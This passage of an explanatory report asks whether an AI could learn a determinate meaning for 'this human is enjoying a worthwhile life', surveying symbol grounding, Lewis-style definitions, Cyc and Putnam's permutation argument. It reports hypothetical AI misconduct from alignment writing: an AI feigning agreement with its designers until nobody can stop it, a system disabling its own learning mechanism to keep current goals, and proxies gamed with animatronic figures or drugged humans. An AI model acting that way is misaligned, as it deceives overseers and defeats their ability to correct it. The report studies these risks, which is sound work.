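# Could an AI learn a determinate meaning for "this human is enjoying a worthwhile life"?

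## What does it mean to ask whether an AI could learn this predicate?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. An AI meant to promote human well-being, that is, how good people's lives are for the people who live them, needs an internal symbol that stands for the right condition. The example here is the statement "this human is enjoying a worthwhile life". An open question is whether this statement's logical relations to other statements, together with contact with the world, could leave an AI only one sensible way to interpret it. The alignment researcher Armstrong (2015) raised a version of this question about happiness in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, but philosophers and cognitive scientists have long argued over how words and symbols come to refer to anything at all.

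Three cases show why it matters which predicate an AI learns. A parent of two small children sleeps badly, worries about money and would not swap her life for any other. Most people would say she is enjoying a worthwhile life. A man lies on a permanent drug drip, feels intense pleasure all day and does nothing else. Most people would say he is not enjoying a worthwhile life, though theories of well-being disagree about such cases. The third case is a video of someone smiling, which is not a human, so the predicate cannot be true of it. An AI that judged by smiles would rank the video above the tired parent, and one that judged by pleasure would rank the man on the drip above her.

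Both mistakes appear in earlier writing about AI. Richard Loosemore's essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes a 2012 New Yorker article in which Gary Marcus warned that a computer built to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. The mistake about smiles has a more technical source, Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise positive emotion from faces, voices and body language, and then build an intelligent system that acts to produce many such emotions. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares (2015) replies that the easiest way to satisfy the recogniser is to manufacture huge numbers of small animatronic figures that mimic happiness. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

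Soares argues that patching the goal does not help much. If the designers require real humans, the system may drug those humans, and if the designers forbid drugs, it may stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. To explain why, Soares describes a space with three dimensions: how many human-shaped objects show signs of happiness, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. Nearly everything in human experience sits in one small region of that space, where happy-looking things are about two metres tall and matter a great deal. A system told only to maximise the count has no reason to stay in that region, and the highest counts lie far outside it. So a rough stand-in for "worthwhile life" can work well enough on the people we meet and fail badly once a powerful system searches for the highest score. The argument depends on the system searching hard, since a weak or cautious one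 could have the same error and do little damage.

### The terms

A *predicate* is an expression that is true or false of things, such as "is asleep". The target predicate, W for short, takes a human h and a time t. Its value, W(h, t), can be a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the human fully meets the condition at that time and 0 means the human fails to meet it. Most people would score the parent close to 1 and the man on the drip close to 0. The video provides no human to use as h.

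The *extension* of a predicate is the set of all cases, actual and possible, to which it applies. The predicate "this human is enjoying a worthwhile life, and no machine has rewritten this human's memories" is a near-copy of W. If no machine has ever done this, both predicates apply to the same people among everyone who has ever lived, but their extensions still differ because of possible cases. An AI that had learned the near-copy would make no visible mistake until someone built such a machine.

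An *interpretation* assigns things, properties and relations to the words or symbols of a language or a machine. Under one interpretation, the symbol W stands for living a worthwhile life. Under another it stands for smiling, and under a third for owning a bicycle. The letter itself gives us no reason to prefer any of these interpretations.

*Logical constraints* rule out some interpretations of a word. They are sentences that relate the word to other words and that every acceptable interpretation must make true. For example, "nobody who is dead is enjoying a worthwhile life" rules out reading W as "someone remembers this human fondly", because people remember many of the dead fondly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes SHRDLU, a 1968 program that took English commands about toy blocks in a virtual world. SHRDLU used axioms, such as one that no two blocks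 can be in the same place at once, to discard readings of a sentence that would violate them. But the constraint about the dead excludes the fond-memory reading only if "dead" already means dead. If an interpretation may also change the meaning of "dead", the constraint rules out much less.

A symbol therefore needs *grounding*, which is whatever connects it to the thing it stands for, beyond its relations to other symbols. For W, this might be a causal history in which a machine's symbol became active around people whose lives were going well and stayed inactive around other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five senses of "grounding" in the literature, including a link from words to sensory images, common ground between two speakers, and a word's relations to other words, which the term "logical constraint" covers here. They argue that the sense central to the problem is the referential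 one, in which a representation connects to something in the world, and "grounding" has that sense here.

A predicate is *determinate* if it has only one acceptable interpretation, and *partly determinate* if its acceptable interpretations agree on some cases and differ on others. W may well be partly determinate. Its acceptable interpretations might all include the parent and exclude the video, but differ on a man who is content only because he believes his family's lies.

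### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the grounding problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was writing about symbol systems in a strict sense. In such a system, a machine combines tokens according to explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, and an outsider can give the whole arrangement a systematic meaning. Harnad asked how that meaning could belong to the system itself, when it seems to come entirely from the people who read the symbols.

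Harnad's illustration has an easier and a harder version. In the easier one, you must learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads you from one string of meaningless shapes to another, which Harnad calls a merry-go-round. He thought this difficult but not hopeless, since cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. In the harder version, you must learn Chinese as your *first* language from the same dictionary. Harnad thought that impossible, and added in a note that access to the whole of Chinese literature would not help.

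The circularity is easy to find in English dictionaries. Many explain "worthwhile" through "worth", "worth" through "value", and "value" through "worth" again. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) concludes more generally that a reader who has to look up every word in every definition eventually comes full circle without having learned a single meaning, so people must learn at least some words by other means. The paper also examines how many words must be learned this way.

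Harnad proposed using the senses to connect words to the world, so that they aren't defined only by other words. A system first learns to pick out horses and stripes from sensory input, and attaches names to the two categories. It can then define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes", and the new word inherits its connection to the world from the old ones. In principle, somebody who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one. But there is no agreed list of simpler categories that would define W the way "horse" and "stripes" define "zebra". Nor does a life that is going well have a characteristic look, as a horse does, which the tired parent and the smiling video both show.

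Harnad's problem grew out of an argument the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room carrying out a computer program by hand. Chinese symbols come in, he manipulates them by shape according to the rules, and he passes out replies that a Chinese speaker could not tell from a native's. Searle still understands no Chinese, and he concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand any either. One standard reply is that the whole system of man, manuals and room understands Chinese. Another is that adding cameras and microphones would produce understanding. Müller, in *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025), reports that Searle answered the second reply by saying that the sensors supply "just more Chinese". Müller takes the upshot to be more a challenge than a proof, in that anyone who believes a symbol-manipulating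 system can understand must now explain how.

Searle's and Harnad's thought experiments address different questions, though people often conflate them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for example, puts Harnad's dictionary inside Searle's room. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle's argument is about understanding, which he leaves unexplained, and that he directs it at every kind of AI, including neural networks. Harnad asks only how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own. He is concerned with rule-based symbolic systems, and he thinks the problem can be solved. The question about W is much closer to Harnad's, since an AI could apply W correctly to every human who will ever live without resolving Searle's doubts about whether it understands.

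Harnad also conceded that, strictly, the problem concerns models of the mind and not AI in general. If an automated dictionary does its job, nobody need care whether its symbols mean anything to it. That concession fits a machine whose output goes to a human reader, who supplies the meaning, but it applies much less well to an AI that acts on W directly, by moving money or prescribing drugs, because no reader interprets the symbol before it affects people.

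Present language models complicate the question because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and use words like "happiness" fluently. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent* (2025) argues that they get round the grounding problem without solving it, because the people who wrote the training texts had already connected their words to the world, and the models borrow those connections. Borrowing might be good enough for promoting worthwhile lives, provided the borrowed predicate keeps its extension.

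### Happiness in code

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants to give an AI the goal of promoting happiness. The programmer needs a utility function, a rule that scores each possible world, here in proportion to the happiness it contains. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it. Defining it in other human words, such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", only postpones the task, because the language has no built-in terms for "enjoyment" or "human nature" either. The definitions have to end in terms the language does have, such as mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

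This is a strong argument against writing W out by hand, but a weaker one against W having a determinate meaning or a machine acquiring it. Soares points out that a programmer who tries to write down an exact criterion for a cat in a video will probably fail, yet one can train a system to recognise cats. Many useful words also have no definition in basic terms. Armstrong, in *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, observes that it is very hard to define "human being" unambiguously in terms of physics, and that any such definition would be open to dispute. People still talk about human beings successfully because each speaker understands roughly what the others mean. So training may get a system past Bostrom's obstacle, but the designer then has to ask which of many possible predicates the training has produced, and whether a rough understanding is good enough for a machine that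 searches hard for the highest score.

### Meaning, learning and motive

Much of the confusion on this topic comes from treating three questions as one: whether "this human is enjoying a worthwhile life" has a determinate meaning, whether an AI could learn that meaning, and whether an AI that had learned it would act on it.

Whether W is determinate is a separate question from whether an AI could learn it. W might be fully determinate and still impossible for an AI to learn, for instance if its extension depended on facts about experience that no instrument could detect. Or W might be only partly determinate, and an AI might learn it as well as any human has, agreeing with people wherever they agree and finding no fact to learn where they don't. It would be odd to say that such an AI had failed to learn W.

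Alignment researchers have most stressed the gap between learning and acting. Soares gives the example of evolution, which, loosely speaking, made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction. Humans have worked this out, but they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. In the same way, a machine could work out precisely what its designers intended and have no inclination to do it. In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher quotes Bostrom making a similar point. A superintelligent AI may well understand that we did not mean what its code represents. But the code sets its goal, so it will care what we meant only when knowing this is useful to that goal, for example to feign agreement until nobody can stop it. Danaher thinks the assumptions behind this scenario of feigned agreement make it considerably less credible.

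Loosemore rejects all of these stories. His essay criticizes their picture of how logic-based systems would handle goals, and what he regards as a misuse of the word "intelligence". Danaher mentions the same criticism, that the stories assume a particular style of AI that nobody has to build. That may be right, and it would be good news for designers, because somebody could then build a system whose understanding of W governs what it does. But it would not show that understanding has this effect in every system, so the distinction between learning and acting would still hold.

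W can appear in two places inside an AI. It can be in the system's model of the world, where it helps to predict what people say and do, or in whatever the system uses to rate outcomes. In Bostrom's example, the AI has the human meaning of "happy" in its model of the world but something else in its goal. Timing makes this mismatch worse. Soares describes a system that currently rates animatronic figures highly and correctly predicts that further training would lower that rating. If the system can remove the mechanism through which it learns, doing so may score higher under its current ratings. Learning W correctly would not prevent this if the system learned it late, or only in its model of the world.

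The rest of this report is about the first two questions, on meaning and learning. They matter whatever the answer to the question about motive, because nobody can aim a system's goal at a condition the system cannot represent, except by consulting people about every case.

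## How could grounding and a web of logical relations restrict the meaning?

Armstrong's 2015 post gives reasons to think that enough structure and enough contact with the world can restrict a symbol to one meaning. The post is about hedonium, which EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines as an arrangement of the universe's resources that produces as much pleasurable experience as possible. One version of the idea is to find the happiest possible state of mind, write it as a program and run copies everywhere. Armstrong asked what such a program would need before anyone could call it happy. Much of his answer applies to any symbol, including an AI's symbol for W.

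He starts with an obviously too simple program whose counter, My_happiness, either rises forever or sits at its maximum. The program also keeps repeating internally that it has ultimate happiness. If "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings in English, the program would run exactly as before. But anyone who had counted it as blissful would then have to count it as being in agony, because its only link to happiness was a word that English speakers recognise.

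### Four Napoleons

Armstrong also imagines four Napoleons who all go through the same mental steps. One is the living emperor in battle. Two are artificial, and their symbols match the things around them in the real world or a virtual one. The last is a Boltzmann brain, a mind assembled by random physical fluctuations, which thinks Napoleon's thoughts by coincidence.

According to Armstrong, Searle would say that only the living emperor's thoughts have meaning, because Searle treats organic minds as special. Armstrong also counts the artificial Napoleons' thoughts as meaningful, because they can predict the results of their actions and then check whether they were right. The Boltzmann brain's predictions are wrong or meaningless, and processes it has completely failed to model will almost certainly destroy it at once. A later post, *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, treats the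 match between symbols and things as a correlation.

Armstrong's point is about what the Boltzmann brain's thoughts refer to. We call them Napoleonic only because we know about Napoleon, and if he had never lived we might have no idea what the brain was thinking about. One commenter replied that the brain reasons correctly from the data it has, much as mathematicians reason correctly about perfect circles that exist nowhere, but this reply addresses the brain's reasoning rather than what its thoughts refer to. Armstrong's point matters for W because the Boltzmann brain has every internal relation that the emperor's brain has. If he is right, relations among symbols can single out a meaning only when the world contains something for them to fit.

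### Checking what a symbol means

To tell whether a program's symbols have the meanings their labels suggest, Armstrong would first check whether the program can make basic predictions. A system with some grasp of battles will expect somebody to die in one, and it won't expect the battle to wear a dress. We can interpret those predictions only if we already know what the system means by "die" and "dress", so Armstrong suggests checking whether it wins bets or reaches a goal it seems to have. For W, a system might bet on which people will still say in ten years that they are glad of how they live. A system whose W stood for owning a bicycle would lose money on these bets, but one whose W stood for saying cheerful things to interviewers might do quite well.

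Armstrong would also look at all the symbols together. He writes that if a database of sentences is large and complicated enough, there might be "only one sensible way of grounding the symbols in reality". He suggests defining "sensible" with a complexity prior, a rule that favours interpretations with shorter descriptions. The claim is bolder than it looks, because readers already know what familiar words mean. When we read that Bill Clinton belongs to the collection of U.S. presidents, we think of Clinton at once. Armstrong's analyst would have to start from "Solar radiation waxes to the bowl of ambidexterous anger" and work out, from the structure of all the other sentences, that "solar radiation" means Clinton and "waxes" means "belongs".

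Rapaport (2017) argues, against Searle, that the right kind of symbol manipulation is enough for a computer to understand language. This is a stronger claim than Armstrong needs, since his analyst may look at the world as well as the database.

The remaining check is whether a single symbol has the features we would expect from its meaning. For example, we expect the state "nostalgia for the memory of childhood" to arise when somebody mentions childhood, or when the agent sees a house like the one it grew up in, and to lead to certain topics of conversation. A programmer can easily create a node with that name and connect it to other nodes in the right pattern, so the features are better evidence when nobody designed them in. A value for W that fell after a bereavement and slowly recovered would be better evidence if nobody had given the AI a rule about grief.

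### Calling memory a spatula

Suppose we rename "memory" as "spatula" throughout a program. The relabelling test, which combines these ideas, is whether an outside analyst would still have to conclude that "spatula" means memory. The analyst would not have to if the program only has a token pointing to a place where memory is defined, because someone could change the definition without changing the token. Armstrong thinks that to pass, the program must itself store, retrieve and use many memories every time it runs.

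"Expectation" needs similar support. An expectation concerns future observations, allows for surprise and changes with the evidence, and over time some expectations turn out right and others wrong. Hedonium fits this description poorly, because if the same program runs identically trillions of times, its expectations are either always right or always wrong. Even "could" can easily lose its meaning. If a universe packed with copies leaves an agent no room to explore, one can replace "could explore" with "couldn't explore" without changing how the program runs.

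We can try the test on W by renaming it "gravel". If the AI stores only the sentence "gravel is good", the analyst learns almost nothing about what "gravel" means. If the AI instead stores that only living humans have gravel, that they often have less of it after a bereavement, that extra money increases it more for the very poor than for the rich, and that some people who claim to have it are lying, the analyst can rule out most guesses, but "good mood, averaged over several months" still fits. In the full test, the analyst wouldn't see the English words "bereavement" and "money" either, so they would have to work out what those symbols mean as well.

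A hedonium program must do its own remembering and expecting, because the question is whether the program itself is happy, but an AI that judges human lives can have a symbol for worthwhile human lives without having such a life. Armstrong makes a similar distinction when discussing "mind crimes", the harm an AI might do by simulating people so fully that the simulated people suffer. If the AI's prediction module only outputs text about a man in agony, and we can safely redefine the words in that text, nobody has suffered. But the AI as a whole needs a well-grounded symbol for suffering to identify what it should avoid.

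This difference also helps with readers' objections to the post. One commenter thought that Armstrong had confused meaning with experience, and cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that a representation in the brain becomes conscious when, among other things, the whole system can use it and it falls within a felt present. These conditions have no obvious connection with whether symbols refer to anything, and an animal might be as happy as a human. Armstrong replied that the happy thing would then not be a humanlike agent. Either hedonium must be more complex than people expect, or happiness does not require a sophisticated agent. He favoured the first option because he thought a mind needs rich interaction with its environment to count as a mind at all. The dispute matters less for W, because the AI has to identify human lives that are going well and need not feel anything.

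Another commenter proposed filling the universe with wireheaded humans, people given pleasure by direct brain stimulation. That should produce much real pleasure and very few worthwhile experiences. Armstrong asked in what way they would still be human if they never had experiences or used their memories, so that a lobotomy would change nothing. This is a weak reply about pleasure, because someone who cannot think might still feel something.

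### Letting a word name whatever fits

Philosophers of science had already worked out how a set of sentences can give a meaning to a new word. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) explains the method with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb, X gave Z a lead pipe, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names used this way, but they learn what the names mean from the story. X, Y and Z are whichever three people fit the whole story. If it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other trio, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

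W can take the place of X. Write T[W] for one long sentence that joins together everything we want to assert about W. Frank Ramsey's step was to replace the new word with a variable:

∃x T[x]

In words, something fits all the sentences. Rudolf Carnap added a conditional, which means that if anything fits, W does:

∃x T[x] → T[W]

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, went further and turned the sentences into a definition:

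W = the one and only x such that T[x]

*Implicit Definitions, Part 2* points out that this is really an explicit definition. The post also objects that the method works only for names, whereas W is a predicate. Lewis avoids this problem by naming the property, so that "h is enjoying a worthwhile life at t" becomes "h has the property W at t".

The right-hand side may contain any word that we already understand, even if we cannot analyse it. This makes Lewis's task much easier than that of Bostrom's programmer, who had only the terms of a programming language. A machine has this advantage only if some of its other symbols already have meanings.

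Sometimes nothing fits a theory well enough for its terms to refer to anything. "Phlogiston", the supposed substance that burning releases, names nothing because the theory that introduced it was badly wrong. Lewis allows for small mistakes. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 and the true time was 11:37, the names still refer to the people who best fit his story, provided they fit closely enough and no one else fits equally well.

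Lewis is much stricter when several things fit equally well. He says that if two trios fit the detective's story, then X, Y and Z name nobody. Carnap's conditional instead lets the names apply to one trio or the other without settling which. Lewis's rule seems too strict for W. If two conditions fitted everything people say about worthwhile lives and differed only over the man whose family lies to him, most of us would call W partly determinate rather than conclude that nobody has ever had a worthwhile life.

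Lewis thought it reasonable to hope for a single fit. He held that a good theory may well turn out to have one, but he did not claim that its wording guarantees this. Adding sentences to a theory reduces the risk that several things fit it but raises the risk that nothing does.

The sentences about W could come from platitudes. For words like "pain", Lewis proposed collecting platitudes about how mental states, sensations and behaviour cause one another, but only those that everyone knows and that everyone knows everyone else knows. Jackson and Pettit, in *Moral Functionalism*, apply the method to ethics, so that "morally right" applies to whatever has the property that plays the role of rightness in "folk morality", the ordinary theory of right and wrong. W needs both kinds of platitude, because "enjoying" is partly a psychological word and "worthwhile" is an evaluative word.

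### Ten sentences about a worthwhile life

Each sentence below excludes a rival meaning for W, provided that its other words keep their ordinary meanings.

| Sentence | Rival meaning | Why the rival fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only living humans enjoy worthwhile lives. | looks happy | A video or a doll can look happy. |
| Falling asleep does not stop someone from enjoying a worthwhile life. | is feeling pleasure now | A dreamless sleeper feels no pleasure. |
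| Someone with a worthwhile life can have a terrible week. | is free from suffering | People suffer during terrible weeks. |
| Intense pleasure from a drug is not enough for a worthwhile life. | feels far more pleasure than pain | The man on the drip does. |
| People sometimes say that their lives are going well when they aren't. | says that life is going well | Fear or politeness can produce the same words. |
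| Some poor people have worthwhile lives and some rich people don't. | is wealthy | Wealth would sort these people the other way. |
| Losing the people you love usually makes your life go worse. | is physically healthy | Bereaved people can be in perfect health. |
| A monk and a racing driver can both have worthwhile lives. | lives as the AI's designers do | At most one of them is likely to. |
| People who love you want you to have a worthwhile life for your own sake. | is useful to others | An exhausted servant can be very useful. |
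| Killing someone who has a worthwhile life takes something good from them, even if it is painless. | has no unmet wishes | Heavy sedation can remove every wish and leave little to lose. |

Together, the sentences exclude more candidate meanings than any one of them does alone. The sentence about sleep excludes momentary pleasure but not average pleasure over a year, which the sentence about drugs excludes.

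Counting the possible answers in four cases shows how such sentences restrict the meaning. The cases are the tired parent while awake, the same parent asleep that night, the man on the drip, and the man who believes his family's lies. If W is either true or false in each case, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers. The sentence about sleep requires the same answer for the parent awake and asleep, which leaves 8. The sentence about drugs fixes the answer for the man on the drip, which leaves 4. Suppose we add an eleventh sentence: anyone who knows the facts about her life and would not swap it for any other is enjoying a worthwhile one. This fixes the answers for the parent and leaves 2 sets, which differ only over the deceived man.

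Nothing in the table settles his case. Each further case that the sentences don't settle can double the number of sets of answers consistent with them, so twenty such cases could turn 2 sets into about 2 million. The near-copy of W with the clause about machines that rewrite memories is also consistent with all ten sentences.

These sentences may not be part of what "worthwhile life" means. *Against analytic moral functionalism* (2000) raises this problem for Jackson and Pettit. Hermann Göring understood every word of the claim that all human beings have equal moral standing, but rejected it because he held an appalling moral view. Similarly, someone who thinks only pleasure matters can reject the sentence about drugs while understanding every word of it.

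That is a good reason not to treat the whole table as a dictionary entry. A designer can still use the sentence about drugs to restrict an AI's interpretation, because a sentence only has to be true to rule out a wrong interpretation. But designers who disagree about whether the sentence is true will write different lists, and their AIs may learn different predicates.

### Thirty million sentences by hand

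The largest attempt to write down such sentences by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat launched in 1984. His earlier programs, which searched for new mathematical ideas, had started well and then stalled, and he concluded that they lacked common sense. Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts his team wrote down to supply it: people eat only while they are awake, nobody remembers the future, and cutting a lump of peanut butter in half makes two smaller lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half does not make two tables. Such facts rarely appear even in children's encyclopedias, because stating them would confuse or insult the reader.

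Cyc's staff wrote these facts as axioms in a formal logic. They could build new terms from old ones, for example with a function that takes France and returns the government of France. Lenat expected that, once Cyc held enough knowledge, it would learn for itself by reading ordinary text and running scientific experiments.

By 2016 the company behind Cyc thought the system was ready for commercial work. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Cyc's knowledge included the facts that Isaac Newton is no longer alive and that an apple is not bigger than a person. But the independent learning never succeeded. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a history of the project by Yuxi Liu, who estimates that Cyc reached about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. Liu concludes that Cyc failed,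 despite Lenat's repeated predictions of a breakthrough.

Other writers have been kinder. Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, but admits that he never managed to use it. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus credits Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work.

Armstrong blames the failure of old-fashioned symbolic AI on symbols that did not encode true understanding. That may be correct, but Cyc is only indirect evidence about determinacy, because a database could fail to reason and learn as Lenat wanted and still have only one sensible interpretation. Cyc does show how much work it takes to write constraints by hand, and facts about apples and peanut butter are the easy part, since hardly anyone disputes them.

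### Many weak constraints

Richard Loosemore thinks that the weakness lies in the logical approach itself. His alternative in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* is "swarm relaxation". The basic elements of such a system need not stand for anything on their own. They keep adjusting to one another so as to satisfy large numbers of weak constraints, each of which favours some conclusions without forcing them. A simple way to express the goal is to look for the interpretation I that makes this sum as large as possible:

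w₁s₁(I) + w₂s₂(I) + … + wₙsₙ(I)

Here sᵢ(I) measures how well the interpretation satisfies constraint i, and wᵢ is the weight of that constraint. Loosemore's systems would not calculate this sum explicitly, but it shows how the approach differs from a list of axioms. One false sentence does little harm if hundreds of others favor the right interpretation. Lewis's nearest-fit rule has a similar effect.

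Loosemore observed that nobody had built a logic-based system with human-level general intelligence, whereas about seven billion humans already think by relaxing weak constraints. He conceded that nobody had built a complete AI of the kind he proposed either. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are much closer to his proposal than to Cyc.

In the discussion under the essay, Loosemore applied the idea to psychological manipulation. He thought an AI that must not force people to do things would not treat manipulating them by text as permissible. Its concept of manipulation would involve a cluster of features, such as intentional deception, that would connect manipulation with harm and force without anybody having to list the case. He even claimed that designers could rule out nasty surprises altogether, arguing that the influence of a small group of constraints shrinks towards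 zero as the total number grows, like the influence of a few molecules in a gas.

The other participant doubted that errors in the constraints would be independent, which matters a lot. Suppose that 101 equally weighted constraints bear on a case, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of the constraints are wrong is less than one in a billion billion. If the constraints are always wrong together, it is one in ten. The constraints on W could well share a source of error. They would all come from people who have never encountered a machine that rewrites memories, so they might all be wrong about the first person who has used one.

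In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala concedes to Loosemore that an AI that responded to "maximise human happiness" by putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be ignoring so much context that it should have failed far easier tests. For example, it might have written a sonnet when told to put a red block on a green one. Sotala also grants that learning complex concepts may be easier than he once believed, since a program trained on a simple language task can pick up many regularities of the world as a side effect.

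He still defends what he calls the Weak Difficulty Thesis, that human values are harder to learn and internalise correctly than most other concepts. One of his reasons is that values may have many degrees of freedom, so a system could agree with people in every test and later extend those values in ways most people would reject. He contrasts this with the view of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a system consistently taught human values as it grows to human-level intelligence will very likely end up acting on them.

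Sotala gives an example of how long a wrong interpretation can survive. He once spoke with someone who was very high on the psychopathy spectrum and reported having no emotional empathy. Until a rather late age, this person believed that people cried as a conscious strategy to get sympathy. The person was socially successful, even charismatic, but gave up the theory only when a partner was crying in their arms. Years of daily contact with people had not corrected a badly mistaken reading of "in pain". Evidence eventually corrected it, and the person now claims a sophisticated intellectual understanding of other people's feelings.

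### Borrowing an AI's own definitions

In a separate 2015 post, Armstrong also considered whether designers could avoid handwritten lists by extracting and using a superintelligent AI's own definitions of "human" and "happy". Such an AI would probably form good definitions whatever its goals were, because it would need to predict people and hold convincing conversations with them.

Armstrong uses football as an example. A football match and a football video game both have two teams of eleven players, a ball that follows certain equations, and a field with different zones. As the list of shared features grows, it comes to include most of what people care about in the game. Armstrong suggests that a model detailed enough to fit both versions could serve as the definition of football. One test is whether an AI with the model can discuss every aspect of the game with devoted fans, train a team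 to win the World Cup, and program a successful video game. A better test is whether a second AI that knows nothing about football can do the same once it is given the model. Unlike in Cyc, where people chose the features and gave them suggestive names, the AI here keeps whatever features help it predict the game.

To define "human", the plan is to build an AI that aims only to model people as accurately as possible, store its model in a separate module and turn the AI off. The designers then use the module as the definition of "human" in another AI's goal. The same procedure for W would move the predicate from a system's world model, where getting it right improves prediction, into the part that rates outcomes.

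Armstrong saw that the model might be too general, such as a few statistical rules, or too specific, such as a list of everyone now alive down to the positions of their atoms. His remedy was to produce many models and count something as human if any of them did. Some resources would go to things that are not human, but he considered that mere waste. The remedy works badly for W, because the man on the drip would qualify if one of the models measured pleasure. Requiring all the models to agree would exclude him, but the pleasure model might then also exclude the tired parent.

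Unfamiliar cases cause trouble too. Armstrong expected an AI with a good model of football to classify a game played with strangely artificial limbs as something else, or as merely similar to football. This caution helps to avoid fakes, but when applied to people it could prevent improvements. If nobody today has anything close to true freedom, a model of present-day humans would leave it out, and a model of present-day worthwhile lives might fail to recognise much better ones. Armstrong suggested letting certain features change within limits, or letting the modelled humans decide which changes to allow, though he worried that the AI might fool or seduce them.

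One reader objected to using any model as a definition. A model is an approximation that people can improve with new evidence, but once it becomes the definition, nothing can count as evidence against it. Armstrong's plan lets people correct the model before installing it. After that, an AI with a mistaken model of W would treat its mistakes about worthwhile lives as true by definition.

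## Can logical constraints alone leave only one interpretation?

The ten sentences about worthwhile lives excluded rival meanings for W only because their other words kept their ordinary meanings. A machine that starts with bare symbols has no such words. If an interpreter may reassign every symbol at once, no list of sentences about several people, however long, leaves a single interpretation. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam and requires little mathematics.

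### Swapping four people

Suppose a language has four names, a, b, c and d, which refer to Ana, Ben, Carl and Dora. Ana's and Ben's lives are going well, and Carl's and Dora's are going badly. On the ordinary interpretation W applies to Ana and Ben, so these sentences are true:

W(a), W(b), not-W(c), not-W(d)

We can now swap Ana with Carl and Ben with Dora, both in what the names refer to and in what the predicates apply to. The table adds two more predicates to show that the swap applies to them too.

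| Symbol | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| a | Ana | Carl |
| b | Ben | Dora |
| c | Carl | Ana |
| d | Dora | Ben |
| W | Ana and Ben | Carl and Dora |
| grieves | Carl | Ana |
| loves | Ana loves Dora | Carl loves Ben |

W(a) was true because a referred to Ana and W applied to her. It is still true, because a now refers to Carl and W now applies to Carl and Dora. Not-W(c) is also still true, because c now refers to Ana, and W no longer applies to her. Every sentence keeps its truth value, but W now applies to the two people whose lives are going badly.

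The same thing happens with any sentence in the language. Write π for the swap, so that π(Ana) is Carl. If a name used to refer to r, it now refers to π(r), and if a predicate used to apply to the people in a set E, it now applies to their partners, the set π(E). Since π matches people one to one,

r is in E exactly when π(r) is in π(E)

The simplest sentences therefore have the same truth values on both interpretations. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so these words can't introduce a difference. "Someone" and "everyone" can't either, because if somebody meets a condition on the ordinary interpretation, that person's partner meets it on the swapped one.

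There are 24 ways to arrange four people, including the one that leaves everybody in place, and each gives an interpretation on which the same sentences are true. W picks out each possible pair of people in four of these interpretations. So the sentences determine that W applies to two people, but not which two.

A designer might try to repair this by adding "nobody who grieves is enjoying a worthwhile life". The sentence is true on the ordinary interpretation, because Carl grieves and W doesn't apply to him. It is also true on the swapped interpretation, where "grieves" applies to Ana and W doesn't. Any further sentence will either use symbols the interpreter has already swapped or introduce new ones that can be swapped in the same way. In *Models and Reality*, with an example about cats and dogs instead of people, Putnam (1980) points out that even the set of *all* true sentences would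 not single out one interpretation.

Others argued like this before Putnam. According to Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, John Wallace had worked out explicit versions by the mid-1970s, which Hartry Field and Donald Davidson discussed, and W. V. Quine's earlier work had laid the groundwork for them.

Facts about what would have happened don't settle the meaning of W either, if they come only as more sentences. The extension of W includes possible cases, and a swap that suits the actual world might go wrong in a world where Carl is thriving and Ana is miserable. But the swap can differ from world to world. The theorem in the *Appendix* to Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) covers any interpretation on which at least one predicate applies to some things but not to everything in at least one possible world. It shows that a different interpretation makes exactly the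 same sentences true in every possible world. The proof chooses a separate rearrangement for each world. In worlds where a chosen predicate applies to some things and not others, the rearrangement changes what the predicate applies to. In all other worlds, it leaves everything in place.

### Changing how many things there are

*Models and Reality* gives the most prominence to a different piece of mathematics, the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. It concerns first-order logic, in which "everything" and "something" range over things but not properties. A *model* of some sentences is an interpretation that makes them all true. An infinite collection is *countable* if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. The theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem*, is that any set of first-order sentences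 with an infinite model has a countable one. An upward version adds that a countable set of sentences with an infinite model has models of every infinite size.

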